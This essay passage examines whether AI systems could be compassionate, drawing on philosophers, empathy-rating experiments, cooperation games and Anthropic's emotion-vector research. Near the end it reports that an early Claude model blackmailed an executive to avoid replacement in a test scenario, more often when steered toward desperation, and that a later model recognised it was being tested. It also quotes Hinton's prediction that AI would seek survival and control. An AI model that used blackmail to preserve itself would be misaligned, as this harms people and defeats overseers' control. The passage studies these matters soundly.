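Sparrow says something similar about remorse. To call a machine moral, people would have to make sense of the idea that guilt had blighted its life or that forgiveness had transformed it. They can call remorse genuine only where they can also imagine it being fake, and they tell the two apart by looking at faces, listening to voices and sharing a life with someone. Sparrow thinks no amount of output from a machine would settle whether it really felt remorse. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, ask what it would mean to say that something resembling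 a filing cabinet felt remorse. They accept that the details of this argument are controversial, since many philosophers deny that minds are necessarily connected to expressive bodies.

This bears more directly on comfort than on help. The old woman doesn't need anyone to take responsibility for the cloth on her wound, but she would want someone to take responsibility for the words "help is coming". Sparrow and Flenady borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but shows no sign of grabbing his favourite toy and running. He doesn't yet grasp what he is saying, because he doesn't see what should follow from it. The mimic is like this child, since it plays "help is coming" and calls nobody. The trained helper could play the same words after calling an ambulance, but Sparrow and Flenady would still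 deny that it had *told* the woman anything, because nobody can hold it responsible if the ambulance never comes.

The argument about faces is weaker. Some people are born with facial paralysis and can't smile or frown, yet their friends learn to recognise their remorse from their voices and from what they do next. Sparrow can say that these people have human bodies and lives, and that he never relied on the face alone. But then a machine that lived among people for many years might gradually give them enough evidence to recognise its remorse too. Sparrow partly accepts this, saying that if machines did establish themselves alongside us in this way, it would be unclear whether they were still machines. That makes his conclusion easier to defend, but it also means he hasn't ruled out that something people build could have compassion.

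### Gogoshin's reply

*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) changes the story about Adam. In the new version, an AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam can't decide what to do about his father, and time is running out. He considers flipping a coin, but that seems flippant. He then considers asking whoever knew his father best, but that is Adam himself. Since Hal probably knows Adam best, Adam consults Hal, knowing that he will have to live with the decision himself. Gogoshin expects readers to find nothing wrong with this.

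The new Adam is a better man than the old one even before Hal tells him anything, because he is distressed, doesn't hand over the responsibility, and uses Hal to find out what he himself cares about. Hal mostly shows Adam his own values rather than giving him wise advice. If Adam had been callous, an accurate Hal would have predicted a callous choice. Gogoshin admits that Hal need not have any values of its own, and that the example therefore doesn't show what it is to be ethical.

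Gogoshin also points out that people usually know what they ought to do and fail through selfishness, weakness of will or inattention. Hal might follow its own advice more easily than a human being would. This is a fair point about conduct. A robot on its way to record a talk about the Good Samaritan wouldn't be too flustered to notice a man groaning in a doorway, though it might still fail to notice him if its designers had given punctuality too much weight.

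A third reply concerns remorse. Gogoshin accepts that remorse, or the thought of it, keeps people in line and helps them trust one another. But this may only be how *human* morality works. Something else might be able to detect what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse.

Remorse is part of caring about someone. A machine that behaved well could do without it only if remorse were merely a punishment that improves people's behaviour. The despairing Samaritan's lifelong grief convinces people that he loved the man he couldn't help. If a helper lost a patient through a careless slip and was never troubled by it, people would doubt that she had cared about him, even if she had otherwise done everything right. So Gogoshin's reply defends a machine that acts well more successfully than one that has compassion.

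### Can something that feels nothing have a reason?

Carissa Véliz (2021), who doesn't rely on Gaita, argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms could not be moral agents because they are not sentient. By sentience she means, at a minimum, being able to feel pleasure and pain. She compares algorithms to the "zombies" of philosophy of mind, imaginary creatures that are physically just like human beings and behave like them but have no experiences. She imagines a zombie that gives to charity and protects the weak without ever feeling pity or guilt. She thinks that algorithms are already a little like this zombie, and that it could not be a moral agent either, for the same reason.

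Véliz describes a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The robot has no idea what aching arms feel like and no wish to relieve them, so Véliz says the woman's struggle is only an instruction to it, not a reason. Similarly, if someone asks a zombie that has never felt pain to get off her foot because it hurts, it is doubtful that the zombie moves for that reason. A being that feels nothing might have a list of "values" with a number beside each, but none of them would matter to it.

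This directly challenges anyone who thinks that responsiveness to suffering is enough. The trained helper tracks the old woman's bleeding as closely as a paramedic does, and unlike the novice chef who obeys a voice in his ear, it acts without being told what to do. But Véliz can point out that even Arpaly, who gives Huck Finn credit for responding to a reason he couldn't state, requires a morally responsible agent to *care* about such reasons. Under that requirement, whether the table's "yes" for the trained helper is correct depends on whether caring requires feeling.

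Véliz doesn't require a helper to feel something every time. A nurse who goes to a moaning patient at the end of a double shift may feel nothing, but she knows what pain is. A helper also doesn't need to have felt the same pain. Véliz says that someone who has never given birth can still pity a woman in labour. By the same reasoning, people born unable to feel physical pain can have compassion for those in pain, because they know what it is to be frightened, lonely or ashamed.

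Véliz says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that people can only program it one way or another. This part of her case is out of date, since anyone can now tell a language model that a dinner guest is diabetic and get a different menu. Véliz could call this a new instruction rather than a reason, but her argument would then depend entirely on the machine's lack of feeling, and no longer on any rigidity in its behaviour.

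She also worries that if people blame machines, the engineers and companies responsible for them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine a moral agent, but it doesn't show whether the machine is one, since people would be tempted to blame a truly compassionate machine too.

Véliz's most useful evidence comes from psychopaths. Some are highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but they show no remorse or sympathy for their victims. She uses them to answer the view that a clever enough machine would become moral. But psychopaths can feel pain and pleasure, so they equally show that sentience isn't enough for compassion. If engineers managed to build a robot that could suffer, it might care only about its own suffering. The feeling helper is a candidate for compassion because its distress is *about* the man on the pavement.

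### Does a machine have a face?

David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, thinks people should stop looking for a property such as sentience. He draws on Levinas, for whom another person's claim on us comes before any theory about that person. A review published by LSE quotes Gunkel's statement that any entity, including a domestic robot, is "first and foremost experienced in relationship to us". In his view, people decide how to respond to a robot in the encounter itself, without first having to find out whether it has sentience or a similar property.

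Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* describes Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh's suggestion that an animal acquires a "face" partly when people name it and let it live in their homes. A pet pig called Rosie has a face for the family that feeds her, while the pigs on a farm may not. People also name their robot vacuum cleaners, so a robot might acquire a face in a similar way.

Niklas Toivakainen, who also uses Levinas, thinks that this distorts what Levinas saw. In his view, people are in an ethical relationship with other human beings and living animals whether they like it or not, and they don't create that relationship by giving names. Artefacts are tied to human beings differently, since a pencil is a pencil only because of its place in people's lives. He suspects that the wish to give machines a face expresses a fantasy of escaping responsibility, in which a machine compensates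 for what people are failing to do for one another. A family that buys a robotic seal for a lonely grandmother, for example, still has to ask why nobody visits her, even though she may enjoy the seal.

If the hospital where Gaita worked had bought a robot with the nun's gentle voice and manner, the patients might well have been happier. But Gaita could hardly have learned from the robot how precious the patients were, and he might reasonably have concluded that the hospital had found a cheaper way to leave them without human company.

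Toivakainen's suspicion is often justified, but it concerns the people who want such machines. A lonely man may have a bad motive for believing that his robot cares about him and still be right. Gunkel's argument doesn't settle this either, because he asks whether people can owe anything to a robot, whereas compassion requires that the robot can respond to people. A doll isn't compassionate, however much a child may care for it, because it doesn't mind if someone hurts her.

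### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

John Danaher, like Gunkel, writes about what people owe to robots. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* treats both views as kinds of minimalism because they ask for so little. Under Danaher's theory, ethical behaviourism, if a robot consistently behaves like a creature that has moral status, people should give it the same status. He doesn't deny that sentience may be what matters, but he argues that behaviour is enough to justify believing that a robot is sentient, since nobody can observe anyone else's feelings directly. He counts brain activity as behaviour, but says that scientists learned what it means by asking people how they felt.

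He asks the reader to imagine learning that their spouse of twenty years is an alien with silicon-based biology. She is as loving and supportive as ever, and it would be cruel to decide because of a blood test that she had never mattered.

Danaher doesn't extend this argument to compassion, but somebody could. If the silicon wife has sat up with her husband through every illness, it would be odd for him to conclude that she never cared. If her behaviour justifies him in believing that she cared, the same behaviour in a robot should justify believing that the robot cares.

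Danaher's standard would exclude the mimic because it requires consistent behaviour. He gives the example of a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg and is running up and down the street the next day. A few minutes with the mimic would reveal a similar inconsistency. The trained helper is a harder case because its first aid would pass any test. But a compassionate person also does things that are no use to the patient, such as thinking about him on the way home. If the trained helper did nothing of this kind, that would count against it under Danaher's standard, though it would pass if its engineers then trained it to ask after former patients.

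*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) suggests why many people will feel cheated at this point. It argues that the strongest version of Danaher's theory relies on inference to the best explanation. When a human friend asks after a patient, the best explanation is usually that he cares, but if a robot's engineers rewarded it for asking, the reward could explain its behaviour instead. Danaher replies to such worries that a consistent performance can itself verify what lies behind it. But the strength of that evidence depends on how the performance came about. Tears at a funeral are good evidence of grief, while an actor's tears on stage are poor evidence of it, even if he cries every night.

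### Whose compassion would it be?

In an objection that Danaher discusses, Michael Hauskeller argues that as long as people can explain a robot's loving behaviour by saying that someone designed and programmed it, they have no good reason to think that the behaviour expresses anything. On this view, a trained response should be attributed to the trainer.

But human compassion has an origin too. Natural selection shaped the mothers who pick up crying babies, and their own parents trained them further. A father tells his son, "Look, she's crying, give it back," and praises him when he does. For a while the boy may only want the praise. Later he minds that the girl is crying, and nobody would say that his father is the one who minds. Gogoshin makes the same point about values, which in humans also come at least partly from outside. Philosophers such as Frankfurt usually say that a person's values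 are her own if she endorses them on reflection, but that endorsement also has a history.

Danaher adds that parents may one day choose their children's genes, and that this wouldn't lower the children's moral status. It wouldn't make their compassion fake either. If a girl's parents had picked her genes to make her kind, and she was upset when her friend broke an arm, she would be responding to her friend's injury, not carrying out her parents' plan.

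An origin therefore doesn't disqualify a response. The evolutionary explanation of a mother's love explains why she has it, so it isn't an alternative to her love, although Hauskeller speaks of an *alternative* explanation. For a machine, the question is whether its training explains the behaviour by giving it some concern for people or without doing so. The mimic's training explains its behaviour completely, without any reference to the injured man. An explanation of the trained helper's behaviour has to mention the man's injury, because training made the helper sensitive to it, but doesn't have to mention any feeling.

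Infants look troubled by other people's pain before anyone could have taught them much about it, so the boy was probably already troubled by it when his father began teaching him. But nobody knows whether training gives a machine anything comparable or only improves its behaviour.

The purpose of the training can also be evidence about an agent's motives. This is compatible with Danaher's point that serving someone else's purpose doesn't lower a creature's status, since people who believe that God made them to serve him don't think less of one another. A company that sells robot companions makes more money if lonely customers feel that the robot cares, so it has an incentive to reward the appearance of caring. Kant's shopkeeper had a similar incentive to look honest. One could test the shopkeeper by watching him with a customer he could safely cheat, and might test the companion by seeing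 what it does when its owner would be better off switching it off and phoning his sister. Children who have learned to act kindly for praise face a similar test when they think no adult is watching.

### Would better moral reasoning help?

Suppose the city replaces the rule-follower's short list with the best moral theory ever written and a faster processor to apply it. When the van hits two people, the rule-follower now chooses correctly between the young man and the old woman, and it can give the young man an excellent explanation of why he has to wait. But unlike the passer-by, it has no concern for either of them that its theory could guide. If people don't derive compassion from reasons, a machine won't acquire it by deriving more conclusions, just as an articulate psychopath doesn't acquire it by taking an ethics course.

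This does not rule out compassion in machines, although some people infer that it does because all machines do is calculate. Neither the arithmetic inside a computer nor the firing of the passer-by's neurons is an argument for helping. A conclusion that it should help isn't what makes the trained helper reach for the cloth, so in this respect it is more like the passer-by than the rule-follower.

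A fall detector also responds without deriving anything, so this resemblance to a compassionate person isn't enough to make a machine compassionate. Its engineers would have to make other people's suffering matter to it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggests something closer to this when he proposes giving AI something like a mother's instincts. The engineers would at least have to reward the machine for how well the people in its care were doing. If they rewarded it for sounding fond of those people, they might build a machine that only mimics compassion.

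## What do present AI systems show about compassion?

Hinton wanted companies to give their AI models "maternal instincts". His concern was human survival, not whether a machine's compassion could be genuine. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that any clever AI would try to stay alive and gain more control, so he expected attempts to dominate it to fail. He knew of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

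Hinton repeated the idea in a 2026 talk in Toronto. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he said that people must make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves" and called this "the best I can do here, so far".

### Mothers and machines

A baby controls its mother by crying, and she usually goes to it without having to work out that she should. So Hinton is proposing to build something like this immediate response into AI. He also expects it to last, because most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose an instinct that keeps people alive. In not wanting to lose it, they would resemble Frankfurt's Luther. A machine that merely obeyed a rule against harming people would have no such motive for keeping the rule.

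But a mother is an awkward model for dealing with adults. She may take a screaming toddler to the doctor, but a lucid man who has fallen in the street has the right to refuse an ambulance. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto described people realising "their full but rather limited potential", as a parent might describe a young child. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

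Boran also reports an objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Computers do lack these, but that rules out a caring machine only if the mechanisms are part of caring itself, rather than just what produces it in mammals. Adoptive parents love their children without having been pregnant, so loving a child doesn't require all the biology of motherhood. But adoptive parents still have living bodies, so their example can't show whether a machine could care without one.

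Boran adds that machines can at best simulate caring, and that simulated caring doesn't guarantee how they will behave when their incentives change. That is a fair worry about safety, but human biology doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, since some parents shake their babies.

A more practical objection is that Hinton hasn't said how to train a maternal instinct. Boran thinks people use the metaphor because they have no satisfying engineering answer. The company Zenodelic.ai claims to have one. Its press release, *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026), describes a "self map" on which engineers attach human welfare and user safety to the system at "power level 10", similar to the numbered values in Véliz's machine. The company was promoting its own product and announced only that the method was ready for testing.

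### What Anthropic is aiming at

What a developer wants, how its model behaves and what state the model is in are separate questions, and answering one may not help much in answering the others. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) mostly concerns the first, describing the character the company wants its Claude language models to have. The company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. By good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply them.

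Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement makes a model harder to predict and evaluate. It thinks clear rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. McDowell would probably agree with Anthropic's general preference for judgement over rules, since he thought nobody could write kindness down as a set of rules.

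Anthropic also tries to explain to its models why it wants certain behavior, so that they can handle situations nobody foresaw. A Wittgensteinian may suspect that explanation is the wrong place to start, because nobody becomes compassionate by reading an explanation of compassion. But parents explain things too, and their explanations work on a child who already minds a little when someone is upset. The constitution can't show whether a model has any comparable concern for the explanations to build on.

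Anthropic admits in Claude's constitution, as quoted by The Decoder, that "We don't fully understand what Claude is". It may not achieve the character it aims for, just as a school can state in its prospectus that it aims to produce kind pupils and still produce some bullies.

Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, which limits what anyone can learn by asking Claude whether it cares. A model trained on a text that describes it as caring will probably describe itself that way, whatever else the training achieves.

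### Replies to people in distress

In most research on AI and empathy, people judge what a model writes. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants. The participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by two replies, one written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview).

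In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five best of ten volunteers. In the other two, they came from trained responders at a crisis helpline in Toronto. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate in all four experiments. In the third, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the helpline responders. The difference was larger when the replies were about bad experiences than good ones.

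In that experiment, GPT-4's lead was 0.38 points among participants who knew which reply came from the AI, less than half its 0.83-point lead among those who didn't. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the label by giving people AI-written replies and telling some recipients that a human had written them. People valued the same replies less when they believed an AI had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes the related paradox stated in its title.

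High ratings for a reply don't show that whatever produced it was compassionate. Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an empathetic reply and got one, but a mimic would also have supplied it. The ratings don't show that the human writers were compassionate either. They were responding to written vignettes on request, and a tired volunteer could write something kind without feeling anything. The helpline responders also had to write their replies, though they normally talk to callers by telephone. Nobody in these experiments could stay on the line until an ambulance came, which a frightened caller might value more than a well-written paragraph.

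The effect of the label is no better as a measure. If a widow learns that the moving letter from her husband's firm goes to every widow, it will mean less to her because she has changed her mind about the sender, even though the words are the same. Rubin's participants may have judged AI in a similar way, and they could be right or wrong. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* gives the example of a parent, whose empathy doesn't become worthless because her child doubts that it is genuine.

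These ratings could even make it harder to find out whether a model cares, because a company could train a model to score well on them without caring. Hinton says in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) that short-term profit drives research for the companies' owners. Some owners may therefore be content with such a model.

### Does reasoning make a model less generous?

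Other researchers look at what models choose instead of how kind they sound. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title and main game from experiments by Rand, Greene and Nowak, whose claim about hurried people has not held up well. In this version of the game, language models decide whether to keep their points or put them into a common pot.

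OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it reason through five or six steps before deciding, it contributed about 60% less often, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first decision reduced its contributions by about 58%.

They then compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer. They also used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated.

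| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Common pot | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 |

The differences in the OpenAI and Google figures are large, but it isn't clear that reasoning caused them. OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, and that training may have taught it to treat a game as a problem with a winning answer. The Claude comparison is fairer because it uses the same model with extended thinking on or off, and cooperation hardly fell with it on. DeepSeek V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without explicit reasoning, so there was little spontaneous generosity for reasoning to reduce.

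The experiment with GPT-4o compares a model with itself, but GPT-4o also wrote the list of steps it had to follow. In the example Li and Shirado give, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", an instruction that would probably lead a person to keep the money too.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The results also don't show that reasoning serves a selfish player well. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

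A player who cared about the others could reason just as carefully and conclude that it should contribute, since the game doubles every point in the pot. So if reasoning did make o1 less generous, that was because of what o1 counted as a reason. The game can't show compassion in GPT-4o either, because nobody in it is suffering and a model that gives away points loses nothing it could use.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

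Researchers can partly see what happens inside a model before it replies. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a characteristic pattern, or vector, for each emotion, such as "sad", "loving" or "desperate".

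The researchers could then measure how strongly each pattern appeared when the model processed other text. In one test, a user says he feels great, has just taken some Tylenol, and wants help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. With the larger dose, the "terrified" pattern was stronger in the later stages of processing, and the difference was clearest just before the reply.

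The user was equally cheerful both times, so the model's processing changed with a danger he hadn't noticed, not with his mood. *Tool or Companion?* describes AI empathy as a simulation that relies on learned linguistic patterns, and that may be correct. But these patterns are sensitive to whether a single digit puts a man's life in danger, and the mimic on the pavement lacked that sensitivity.

The "loving" pattern is weaker evidence of compassion. In another test, it rose just before the model's reply in all eight conversations, including those with a man who had lost his job after fifteen years, someone who was ignoring chest pains, and someone who had just learned that honey never spoils. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model prepares a caring response whatever the user's emotions. Since the pattern also rose when the user wasn't suffering, it is more like the courtesy a good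 receptionist shows everyone than a response to suffering.

The patterns affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues could strengthen or weaken them artificially, which they call steering. They tried this on an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario, where the model learned from company emails that a new system would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced the rate to zero.

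In a similar scenario, the "desperate" pattern rose sharply when the model processed an email in which the executive begged a colleague not to tell anyone, because it would destroy his marriage. The pattern was also strong later, when the model decided to threaten him. The model represented his desperation and used the secret he was desperate to keep as leverage, much as a bully exploits a fear he recognizes in his victim. So a researcher who finds that a model represents someone's distress has found at most something like empathy, not compassion.

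Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns signs of "functional emotions" and say that these don't imply any subjective experience. They found no lasting emotional state that belonged to Claude. The patterns mostly followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the model used much the same ones for any speaker in a dialogue. They compare the model to an author writing a character. An author can write a tender nurse without feeling any tenderness herself. But they add that the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it might keep track of a state without holding it constantly active.

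Goldenberg and Gross think that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. In their view, an emotion affects how a creature interprets its situation and also reorganises how it responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They accept that Claude does something like interpreting its situation, but say that its patterns influence its next words only as any other part of the context would.

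They also object that Claude's patterns are too consistent, since brain studies have found no reliable signature for each human emotion. This objection is hard to reconcile with their view that an emotion doesn't need a biological basis. If a machine can have an emotion without a brain's biology, it could presumably also represent fear more consistently than a brain does.

Their point about reorganisation is better, although they offer no measurements. They argue that a network's attention can't narrow because its computation has a fixed structure. But the weight a language model gives to each earlier word changes with the context, even though its wiring is fixed. Researchers could test whether strengthening the "terrified" pattern makes Claude give much more weight to the dose and little to everything else the user has written.

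### What would count as evidence?

Many easily available observations can't show whether an AI system is compassionate. A model's statement that it cares may only repeat its training, and a high rating measures how its words affected a reader. Speed isn't evidence of compassion either, since GPT-4o took under two seconds on average to make a decision in Li and Shirado's games, where nobody was in trouble.

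Good behaviour in an obvious test is also weak evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenarios because the finished model was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone. Its behaviour there doesn't show what it would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

A better test might resemble Darley and Batson's experiment with the hurried seminarians. Researchers could give a model a long programming job and too little time, without asking it to deal with messages, and leave among the files a message from a stranger who has taken a dangerous overdose. The pressure could come from the work itself, because Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "desperate" pattern rise when Sonnet 4.5 detected, during a programming task, how much of its text allowance it had used.

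If the model interrupted its work to get help, this would be some evidence that the stranger's danger was a reason for it to act. The evidence would be stronger if the model did not seek help when the same words appeared in a novel's manuscript, and if nothing suggested that it had recognised a test. It would be stronger still if helping displeased the user, since a model that had learned only to please its user would have finished the program.

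Steering could then help identify what the model was responding to. If the stranger's danger had moved it to help, we would expect it to carry on programming instead of helping when researchers weakened whatever represented that danger. If it stopped helping only when they weakened whatever represented praise, it would look more like Kant's shopkeeper. Goldenberg and Gross would also want to know whether the message changed the model's attention and priorities for some time afterwards. They say they are ready to call a system's emotion-like states emotions if those states ever reorganise its processing in this way.

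Results like these could satisfy someone who thinks that responsiveness to suffering is enough for compassion, but not someone who thinks compassion requires feeling, because they would distinguish the trained helper from the mimic but not from the feeling helper. To tell the trained helper from the feeling helper, researchers would need to know which physical processes give rise to feeling, and nobody knows that.
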